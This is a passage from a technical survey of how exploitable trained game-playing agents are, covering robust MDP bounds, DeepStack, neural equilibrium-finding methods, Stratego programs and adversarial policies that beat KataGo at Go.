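The greedy bound rests on one property of the update. If two sets of value estimates differ by at most some amount, then after an update they differ by at most γ times that amount. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. In a robust MDP, the update lets the agent choose the best action probabilities in each state while nature chooses the worst transition probabilities in the uncertainty set U. Grand-Clément proves that this update is a contraction too, so the same steps limit the loss in worst-case return to 2γε/(1 − γ). Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, had already extended Singh and Yee's kind of analysis to minimax problems. The robust bound holds under these conditions:

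- The problem has finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1.
- U is closed, convex and rectangular.
- The estimates are within ε of the optimal worst-case values in every state.
- The agent solves the max-min problem in each state exactly.

Rectangularity has a weaker and a stronger form. Under the weaker form, s-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in one state may depend on each other. Under the stronger form, sa-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each action as well. In Grand-Clément's example of the good and bad states, an s-rectangular set can link the two actions so that whatever makes one worse makes the other better, and choosing between them by coin toss each time guarantees about 2.4. An sa-rectangular set does not allow this link, so nature can send both actions to the bad state, and the guarantee falls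 to zero.

The same example shows why U must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If U contains only the two original possibilities and nature must pick one permanently, the agent can guarantee about 4.3 by learning from its first turn. The state-by-state update still returns 2.4 because it ignores learning. If U also includes the mixtures, one of them sends both actions to the good state half the time, so the agent has nothing to learn and 2.4 is correct.

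Without rectangularity, the update still contracts, but the values it converges to are no longer worst-case returns over U. The minimum in each state ignores nature's choices in other states, so the calculation covers a larger, rectangular set. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that state-by-state updating gives the right answer in general only for s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets. Some other sets work when rewards don't depend on the next state, but each of those has the same worst-case returns as some rectangular set. If uncertainties are linked across states, as with the robot's friction, the designer therefore has to widen U to a rectangular set before using this bound.

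Even with rectangularity, the calculation inside a single update can also take too long for practical use, according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023). A designer who approximates that calculation no longer meets the last condition on the list and has to add a term like the δ/(1 − γ) above.

### DeepStack's theorem and DeepStack itself

DeepStack is a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that combines regret minimisation with learned values. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) prove a bound on the method's exploitability. The program doesn't store a complete policy. On each turn, it does the following.

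1. It recalls two lists from its previous turn: how likely it is to hold each possible hand, given how it has played, and an upper limit on what the opponent can expect to win with each possible hand.
2. It builds a tree of the possible bets, usually up to the end of the current betting round.
3. It runs CFR on that tree. At the edge of the tree, a neural network estimates what each hand is worth to each player.
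4. It draws an action from the average policy that CFR produced, updates the two lists and discards the policy.

If the network's error is less than ε and each calculation runs for T iterations, the exploitability of the resulting policy is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More computing time shrinks the second term, but only a better network shrinks the first. The proof in the *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* gives a fuller version, in which the bound after d turns is (2d + 1)jε + (d + 1)k/√T. Errors therefore build up with each new calculation. The proof sets j to the number of separate subgames at the edge of the tree. Before the first face-up cards, that number is at least 22,100, one for each set of three cards that the dealer could turn over.

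The theorem requires the network's error, summed over the opponent's possible hands, to stay below ε in every subgame where the program might use it. It also requires the opponent's limits to come from best-response values and the tree to contain every legal bet. The real program meets none of these conditions.

- The tree contains only a few bet sizes. This reduced it from as many as 10¹⁷ decision points to about 10⁷, so that the program could act in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the step "voids the soundness property" of their theorem.
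- The opponent's limits come from self-play values. In early tests on smaller games, these gave policies that were generally less exploitable, but the choice has no theoretical justification.
- The researchers trained the networks to minimise average error over random poker situations. On situations held back from training, the average error score was 0.026 of the pot for the network used after the fourth face-up card and 0.034 for the one used after the third. No one has established a maximum.

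The supplement also shows that exploitability within one subgame from the last betting round fell as the number of iterations grew. In that round the program calculates to the end of the hand without a network, so the result supports the 1/√T term but does not test the ε term.

Local best response found no weakness in the complete DeepStack program. It lost between 383 and 775 thousandths of a big blind per hand in four settings, though it had won thousands of these units per hand from earlier programs. It lost 602 in the setting that concentrated its 56 bet sizes on the round where DeepStack relies most on its networks. DeepStack also won an average of 492 per hand from 33 professional players over 44,852 hands. These results make large, easily found flaws unlikely, but they don't give an upper limit on exploitability, because local best response can lose to a program that an exact best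 response would beat. The supplement acknowledges that the tests do not prove DeepStack flawless.

### Average error and worst-case error

The bounds on greedy play and on DeepStack require the error to be small in every position, but training makes it small on average over the positions that come up. Suppose a position arises once in 1,000 self-play games, and the policy makes a mistake there that lowers its expected payoff by 1, the value of a win. The policy loses an average of 0.001 per self-play game from this mistake, but an opponent who can force the position in every game gains 1 each time.

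In general, if position s arises with frequency d(s) in training and the policy loses e(s) there, the average loss is Σ d(s)e(s). A new opponent changes the frequencies to d′(s), and the average loss becomes Σ d′(s)e(s). If no position becomes more than C times as frequent, the average loss grows by at most a factor of C. In the example, C is 1,000. If the new opponent reaches a position that never arose in training, no finite C exists, and a low average loss in training doesn't limit the loss at that position.

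Using the average error in the greedy bound gives false assurance. Suppose the mistake comes from a single value estimate that is off by 1, while all the others are exact. The average error per game is about 0.001, so with γ = 0.99 the formula would give a maximum loss of 0.198, but the opponent wins five times that. The correct ε is the maximum error, 1, which gives a bound of 198, too large to rule out any outcome.

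The mistake is also hard to notice. When games end in 1 or −1, the average result over N games has a standard error of about 1/√N, so an evaluator would need roughly four million games to detect a shift of 0.001 at two standard errors.

How much an opponent can gain depends on why the position is rare. If it requires a deal of the cards that occurs once in 1,000 hands, no opponent can make it more frequent, and the policy loses an average of only 0.001 per game from the mistake. If the policy's own choices keep it out of the position, the opponent can't reach it alone. The policy can lose the full 1 when the position is rare only because the self-play partner never chose the moves that lead to it.

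Grand-Clément points out that an optimal policy for a fixed MDP may act badly in states it never visits, because those states don't affect its return. In a game, the opponent helps decide which states the policy visits, so neglected positions matter more than in ordinary decision problems.

Learning theory offers guarantees for approximate values, but these can also be averages. Lagoudakis and Parr cite one for methods that estimate the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of chosen features. The estimate's root-mean-square error, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error those features allow. At γ = 0.99 the factor is about 7, far better than 198, but states the policy seldom visits hardly count in the average. When the learner also tries to improve the policy, one of these methods can diverge. Q-learning is a common way to learn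 the value of each action, and Lagoudakis and Parr describe the guarantees for its game version with approximate values as "essentially none".

### Can training or search close the gap?

One response is to train on a wider range of positions. The DeepStack researchers trained their networks on random hands and pots, including combinations that sensible players would rarely produce, because the solver might pass through them. Wider coverage lowers C, but a large game has too many positions for a low average error to guarantee a low maximum. Even if training visits N positions equally often, the worst error can be N times the average. Random play also rarely follows any particular line. With ten legal moves per turn, it plays a given six-move sequence once in a million attempts on average. Rudolph and colleagues note this problem in ESCHER, a CFR-based method that explores uniformly at random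 and so has difficulty covering the relevant lines of play.

Another response is to change the learning rule so that the last policy converges. Regularised methods penalise a policy for moving too far from a reference policy, which damps the cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors. This can remove the need to store or imitate an average policy, but the penalty also pulls the policy away from equilibrium unless the designer weakens it or updates the reference. Regularisation also does not ensure that training reaches the positions an opponent would choose, so a network can settle on a stable policy and still play badly in a position it met once in 1,000 games.

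Search at play time deals with rare positions more directly, because the program works out a policy for the current position even if training seldom reached it. With hidden information, the search has to consider every hand the player might hold, not just the actual one, and this can make the calculation too large. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, give the example of a poker player holding two kings. If the search considered only deals in which the player has those kings, it would in effect let the opponent know about them.

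Kubíček and Lisý's method, LAMIR, learns a model of the game and groups similar situations to keep this search manageable. In small games, with a large enough model, its policies were less exploitable than those of R-NaD, a regularised self-play method trained alongside it. This is direct evidence that search can lower exploitability. In large games, where some decisions involve more than 10¹⁸ possible states, R-NaD with the search added won up to 80 percent of games against R-NaD alone. That win rate measures playing strength against one opponent, which can go with higher exploitability, as the poker rankings showed. An opponent can also look for positions where LAMIR's learned model or its grouping of situations is wrong.

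## How exploitable are policies trained toward equilibrium?

In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published Cepheus, a program that plays heads-up limit hold'em almost perfectly. A best response to Cepheus wins only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average, compared with 135 thousandths against the least exploitable of the five 2010 competition programs listed earlier. Single-hand results have a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so even a best response would need about 70 million hands before its lead clearly exceeded what luck could produce.

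Cepheus uses a table, not a neural network, to store separate action probabilities for every information set. Its designers computed them with CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero so that the strategy can quickly resume using an action once it starts to do well. They also computed the best response exactly, so the exploitability figure is a measurement of the finished program and does not depend on a convergence proof. Most games are too large for such a table, so researchers train networks to approximate what a table-based algorithm would do.

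### What the neural versions give up

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) uses a separate network for each of the two parts of fictitious play, the best response and the average policy. The best-response network learns to beat the opponent by reinforcement learning. The averaging network learns to mimic the average policy from stored experience (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026, *BluffJAX*). By default, the agent follows the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the averaging network otherwise. The proof that fictitious play converges assumes that both parts are exact, but NFSP only approximates them.

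Double oracle also collects best responses but weights them differently. In each round, it treats the policies found so far as the moves of a small game, called the metagame, solves that game, and adds a best response to the solution. In rock-paper-scissors, a run that starts with "always rock" adds "always paper". The solution to this two-policy metagame is to play paper every time, so the algorithm adds "always scissors", and the solution becomes the uniform policy. Exploitability is 1 with one or two policies and 0 with three. Exploitability always reaches zero eventually, but Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

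Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the neural version of double oracle, trains each best response by reinforcement learning, so every round requires solving a new learning problem. It estimates the metagame's payoffs from sampled games. With 1,000 games per pair of policies and payoffs of 1 or −1, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.03. If training fails to find a response that wins, PSRO can appear to have converged while a large weakness remains.

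CFR needs the value of every action in every information set. A program that only samples games has to correct for how often it plays each line of play. If a line comes up once in 1,000 games, the program multiplies its result by 1,000, and the corrected results vary so much that a network has trouble fitting them. ESCHER avoids the multiplication by training a network to estimate the values directly. The drawback is that it relies on the uniformly random exploration described earlier. ESCHER also trains another network to represent the average policy.

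Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) is a regularised method, so it needs no averaging. In each information set, the new policy is the π that maximises

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

Here q(A) is the value of an action A drawn from π, and πₜ is the current policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference policy ρ, called the magnet, is often uniform. The term with α pulls the policy toward the magnet, and the term with η limits how much the policy changes in one step.

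As in other regularised methods, this pull moves the solution away from equilibrium. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) summarise the theory in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. With a uniform magnet, the method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but still sometimes play worse ones. If two actions differ in value by Δ, the better one is e^(Δ/α) times as likely to be played. At α = 0.1, the policy plays an action that is worse by 0.1 about 37 percent as often as the better one. Some exploitability therefore remains unless α shrinks or the magnet moves.

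Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) periodically replaces its reference policy, called the magnet in magnetic mirror descent, with a more recent policy from training. In neural versions of both methods, the action values are noisy estimates, and an update for one position also changes the policy in others because they share the same parameters.

### Seven methods on five games

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that MMD works because of features it shares with ordinary policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters to raise expected reward. One such method, the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits the size of each update and can give a bonus for randomness. With a uniform magnet, the α term in MMD acts much like that bonus. Yet researchers studying games with hidden information had mostly used PPO as a weak baseline.

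To test the idea, the researchers compared NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD with three generic policy gradient methods: MMD, PPO and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO. They used five games in which they could compute exploitability exactly. One was Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four were the classical and "abrupt" versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and of dark Hex on a 3-by-3 board. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. In both board games, players can't see their opponent's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell picks another cell in the classical version and loses the turn in the abrupt version.

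They drew 50 random settings of the training parameters for each algorithm, or 350 configurations in all, and ran each one three times on every game. They then reran the best five configurations for each algorithm and game with ten new random seeds, to guard against choosing one that was merely lucky. The 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps each, used networks of the same size, and took more than 345,000 CPU hours in total.

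MMD, PPO and PPG had the lowest exploitability and were roughly level. NFSP and R-NaD came close to or matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was uncompetitive in most games and ESCHER in all of them. The ranking was similar in head-to-head matches. No method built on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR outperformed the generic methods.

The size of the remaining exploitability matters as much as the ranking. Exploitability depends on the stakes of a game, so figures from different games are hard to compare. For example, uniformly random play has an exploitability of 0.46 in Kuhn poker and 2.37 in Leduc, according to Reddi and colleagues. In the board games here, payoffs run from −1 to 1, and an exploitability of 1 means a best response wins every game from either seat. The table shows Rudolph and colleagues' figures for PSRO and for table-based solvers after 512 rounds.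 Discounted CFR is a variant of CFR that gives less weight to early regrets.

| Game | Information states | Discounted CFR (table) | Fictitious play (table) | PSRO, best tenth of settings | PSRO, median setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.0000004 | 0.0000002 | 0.72 or less | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.0010 | 0.19 | 0.75 or less | 1.00 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.79 or less | 0.99 |
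| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.0004 | 0.29 | 0.80 or less | 0.99 |

The paper reports that MMD's exploitability is about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex. Dark Hex has no draws, so 0.20 means that a best response wins about 60 percent of games. MMD is far less exploitable than PSRO and close to what exact fictitious play reached in 512 rounds. But its exploitability is about 200 times that of discounted CFR in dark Hex and about 340 times in phantom tic-tac-toe.

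The table-based solvers have the advantage of working through the entire game in every round, which no method can do in larger games. The networks trained for only 10 million steps, while each abrupt game has more than 20 million information states, so the networks cannot have encountered most of those states.

Classical dark Hex is unusual because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. The second player's policy therefore has no effect on exploitability, and a single good policy for the first player is enough for an equilibrium. This probably explains why PSRO found an equilibrium there with some random seeds, though it failed with others under the same settings. Allowing PSRO up to 20 times as many practice games for each best response did not help, possibly because longer training for each response leaves time for fewer responses. With this extra training, exploitability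 for the best tenth of settings began at 0.88 to 0.97 across the four board games.

PPO's poor reputation may be due to a single parameter, the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards randomness. In these games, values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Anyone who used those defaults would have trained a policy that was too predictable.

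Rudolph and colleagues do not regard their hypothesis as proved. Four of the five games are much alike, and the ranking of the algorithms varied somewhat even among these five. They tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of variants. Other parameter settings might suit the losing methods better, and early experiments suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps. The researchers had also predicted the result, so they published their tuning procedure and the results of every run to let readers judge whether the losing methods had a fair chance.

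*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports lower exploitability for a newer variant than for the other methods it compares, but it tests none of the five games above. Its games are Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel, and Liar's Dice with one three-sided die per player.

### Reducing the noise and reaching more positions

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reports the strongest later result on the same kind of measure. It identifies a source of noise in PPO that is especially harmful when good play is random. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 2 picks each half the time, heads and tails are both worth 0 to player 1. But PPO estimates the value of player 1's choice partly from the result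 of that particular game, so its estimate is 1 or −1. In a single-agent task this noise fades as the policy settles on the best actions, but near an equilibrium it persists because the players have to keep randomising.

Variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO) trains a network to estimate the value of each action, and this network can see the hidden information during training. VRPO then averages the estimates over all the actions the players might have taken next, weighted by their probabilities, so the result depends less on the action they happened to take. This reduces noise if the estimates are accurate, but it also introduces any errors they contain.

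Fan and Farina measured exact exploitability in Liar's Dice, abrupt dark Hex and abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, with five random seeds for each method. VRPO used about 5 percent more computation than tuned versions of PPO, MMD and PPG, and its exploitability was more than 15 percent lower. Those baselines had already improved on the results of Rudolph and colleagues. The gain is modest compared with the gap to the table-based solvers, since a 15 percent cut would only lower exploitability from 0.20 to 0.17. Fan and Farina also note that no general convergence theorem covers VRPO, PPO or similar methods with neural networks.

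In no-limit hold'em, VRPO beat the 2022 version of Slumbot by 0.033 ± 0.019 big blinds per hand over a million hands, without searching during play. This win is weak evidence about how VRPO would do against a worst-case opponent. Local best response won about 4 big blinds per hand from Slumbot's 2016 version, so a program can do slightly better than Slumbot and still be very exploitable.

Lanier and colleagues report that Maidment and others lowered exploitability in several games by pulling the policy toward a moving average of its own recent versions instead of uniform play. Lanier and colleagues' own method starts some training games from positions recorded in skilled play, so the policy trains on situations it would rarely reach on its own. With a fixed amount of computation, this lowered exploitability in games that require long sequences of coordinated moves.

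In a game with hidden information, starting training games from recorded positions can distort what the policy learns. Suppose the recorded poker players bet only with strong hands. A policy trained from those positions would learn to fold to every bet, and a real opponent could then bluff it freely. Lanier and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the network a label for whether each game began normally or from a recorded position, and they evaluate the policy with the label set to normal. They still consider it computationally infeasible to find approximate equilibria for games as large as StarCraft.

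### Ataraxos and human opponents

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, far too many to compute a policy's exploitability exactly. The best available evidence comes from strong opponents who try to find the policy's weaknesses.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program trained for less than $8,000. It learns by self-play with MMD-like penalties that start strong and weaken later. During a match, one network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program plays out each candidate move under many such predictions, uses the results to make one more MMD update for the current position, and draws its move from the updated policy.

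Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom the researchers describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, and they spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare between them. They paid him a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4.

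Ataraxos won 15 of its 16 decisive games against Niemeijer. If the two were equally strong and the games independent, the probability of Ataraxos winning at least that many would be about 0.00026. Sokota and colleagues caution that the games were not independent, because Niemeijer changed his play as he learned. With draws counted as half, Ataraxos scored 85 percent, with a rough 95 percent interval of 73 to 97 percent that also relies on the doubtful assumption of independence. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

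The results make it unlikely that Ataraxos has a weakness that an expert can find and use within 20 games, but they don't give a useful upper bound on its exploitability. Niemeijer saw only the moves Ataraxos made, and a trained exploiter may practise against its victim for tens of thousands of games or more.

An opponent whose habits differ greatly from Ataraxos's own could exploit two parts of its design. The network that guesses hidden pieces learned from Ataraxos's own games, and the search assumes that both sides will continue as Ataraxos would. Sokota and colleagues found a related problem when they removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the trained policy. The program's Elo rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 it had with no search, because the search overfitted to quirks of its own network. They also found that weakening the penalties too fast during training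 brought quick early gains but often left the program easy to exploit. The final program avoids both mistakes, but they show that a stronger search or faster progress in self-play can accompany worse results against other opponents.

The results of DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, show how much the opponents' knowledge matters. DeepMind built it with R-NaD, and in 2022 it won 42 of 50 counted games on an online site. Sokota and colleagues point out that those opponents were well below the top level. The opponents also did not know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met, Niemeijer among them.

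Niemeijer had more chances to learn in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per side. He first played 50 games against a version of Ataraxos without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against a version with search that chose its starting arrangements in the same way. Despite his practice against a similar program, he won only 14, lost 31 and drew 5. This suggests that the practice did not reveal a decisive flaw, or at least none that remained once search was added.

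### Trained exploiters

A trained network can probe for weaknesses far longer than a human can. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Solly, an R-NaD program for the bidding game Liar's Poker. In a three-player game, the attacker faced two copies of Solly. It won about 1 unit per game on average against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, and less against later versions. Solly therefore became harder for this kind of attacker to exploit, although the minimax guarantee does not apply to three-player games.

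The results were much worse in a study of the fighting game Street Fighter by Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*. The study tested five ways of training policies for two-player matches:

- Independent PPO trains each side against the other's current version.
- Two-timescale PPO does the same but lets one side learn much more slowly.
- Fictitious self-play and PSRO build up a population of earlier policies.
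- League training, which DeepMind used for StarCraft II, also trains dedicated exploiters whose task is to find weaknesses in the main policies.

Ding froze the policy with the highest Elo rating from each method and trained a PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. A sixth policy had trained only against the game's built-in opponent. The win rates are averages over three random seeds, and each cell gives the figures for a policy playing on the left and on the right of the screen.

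| Training method | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 1082 / 1164 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Two-timescale PPO | 1080 / 919 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Built-in opponent only | – | 0.99 / 0.99 |

No exploiter could beat an equilibrium policy more than about 50 percent of the time. The exploiter beat every policy at least 88 percent of the time, so none was close to equilibrium. Policies trained against other learners were slightly harder to exploit than those trained against the built-in opponent alone. People could also beat the policies fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as blocking and then kicking low at the right moment.

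Elo ratings were a poor guide to exploitability. They predict that the league's left-side policy would win about 95 percent of its matches against independent PPO's right-side policy. Yet the exploiter beat the league policy 94 percent of the time and the PPO policy 91 percent, a difference within the experiment's margin of error. League training had also used about 14 times as many steps as independent PPO. The current main policy had learned to beat the league's exploiters, which had beaten its older versions, but it still lost to a new exploiter.

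Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about the methods. Most of the trained policies were weak enough to lose to the game's built-in opponents, and longer training might have made them harder to exploit. The exploiter also faced one policy at a time, but the convergence guarantees for fictitious play and double oracle cover the mixture of policies in the population, not any single member. An exploiter trained against the full PSRO mixture would have had to beat many policies at once and might have won much less often.

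## Why do superhuman Go programs still lose to weak adversaries?

The Street Fighter policies were weak players, so their losses to trained exploiters might only mean they needed more training. The same doubt applies to an earlier experiment in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), in which Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat simulated humanoids that had learned to compete by self-play. The opponents could often win just by slightly changing the humanoids' behavior. But the humanoids performed below human level, and a much stronger policy might not have had this weakness.

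In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. Amateurs can beat this adversary, but it wins 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour on adjacent points form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

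KataGo's neural network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning, along with a probability for each next move. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, each of which adds about one position to the search. KataGo learns by self-play, training the network to match the results of its search and predict the winner.

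Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker with "gray-box" access, who can run the victim's network on any position but can't read its parameters. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, and KataGo's policy stayed fixed. The training resembled Timbers and colleagues' staged attack on AlphaZero, except that the adversary's opponents included successively later versions of KataGo as well as versions with more search. The adversary's network started from random parameters, which encouraged it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly stronger version of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate its opponent. Its predictions of KataGo's replies left out KataGo's search, because exact predictions would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

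The first adversary exploited a quirk in how KataGo ends games. A game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules used in training count territory differently from the way people usually do. The adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under those rules, and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), about 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so they trained a new adversary against that program.

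### The cyclic attack

The new adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a closed loop, which Go researchers call a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the loop from outside and captures all of it by filling its liberties, which decides the game.

KataGo has a simple defence, which is to capture the stones inside the loop first, since they have few liberties and no way to escape. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that an amateur would defend correctly almost every time. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save its group.

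Against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82 percent of 50 games against one million visits and 72 percent of 50 against ten million. Searching ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With so few games, the 72 percent figure could be off by about 12 points either way. The adversary used only 600 visits, and giving it more did not improve its results.

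These win rates put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the adversary plays each colour equally often, a win rate of 97.3 percent against KataGo at 4,096 visits means an exploitability of at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so the adversary is not simply a better Go player. Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle like this because a stronger program could also beat KataGo without revealing any particular weakness. For the same reason, they tracked how much computation the attacker used. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which they estimated was 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later revised the share to 10 percent.

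People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's game records. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The weakness is not specific to KataGo. Other people have used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The computer adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

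Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. This is a reason to be cautious about programs such as Ataraxos, for which the main evidence comes from a few dozen games against strong human players.

### Adding known attacks to the training data

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and its win rate recovered to 47 percent against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still used a cyclic attack, in a slightly different form.

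Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on two later networks. They developed two attacks against the December 2023 network, which had received a year of this training. One was another cyclic attack. For the other, they started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to make cyclic groups. The resulting adversary found what they call the gift attack and won 91 percent of games against KataGo with 512 visits. They estimate that 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

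In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one stone back. The adversary has arranged the stones so that this recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which a rule called superko forbids. As a result, an adversary group that would otherwise have been captured survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under superko and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

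In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024, this had reduced the gift adversary's win rate from 91 percent to zero (in 200 games) and the cyclic adversary's from 65 percent to 3 percent, at the same search levels as before. The researchers then trained the 2023 version of the cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network for 293 GPU-days. It learned to capture larger, oblong loops and won 56 percent of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training.

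### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The developers of KataGo wanted to keep it strong in ordinary games, so they added few adversarial positions. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defence. They started from the undefended 2022 network and trained KataGo against the original adversary. They then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this process for nine rounds. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

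In each round, KataGo learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the adversary it was training on, with enough search. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries. But it rarely won every game, even against opponents that played very badly by ordinary standards.

The ninth adversary, which trained against the final version of KataGo, beat it in 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. A real attacker might not have access to the intermediate versions, so the researchers also trained a new adversary without them. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Both adversaries used cyclic attacks. The new one leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, then threatens to cut KataGo's loop of stones at a weak point. KataGo connects the loop when it should capture some of the exposed stones, and it loses the whole loop.

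The defence also made KataGo weaker in normal play. When both used 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66 percent of its games to the undefended network it had started from.

### Replacing the network

KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Information about distant stones has to pass through many layers, which might explain KataGo's mistakes about large loops of stones. In a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, any part of the board can affect any other part directly.

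Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to play Go from scratch by self-play, using 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, which the website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes as "just shy of superhuman". It won two of three games against professionals. Despite its different design, the program lost 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer. After the researchers retrained the adversary, the program lost 78 percent of games to it at 65,536 visits.

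The table compares the attacks. The last column shows the total computation used to create the adversary, including earlier versions it built on, divided by the computation used to create the victim.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
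| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger loops | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

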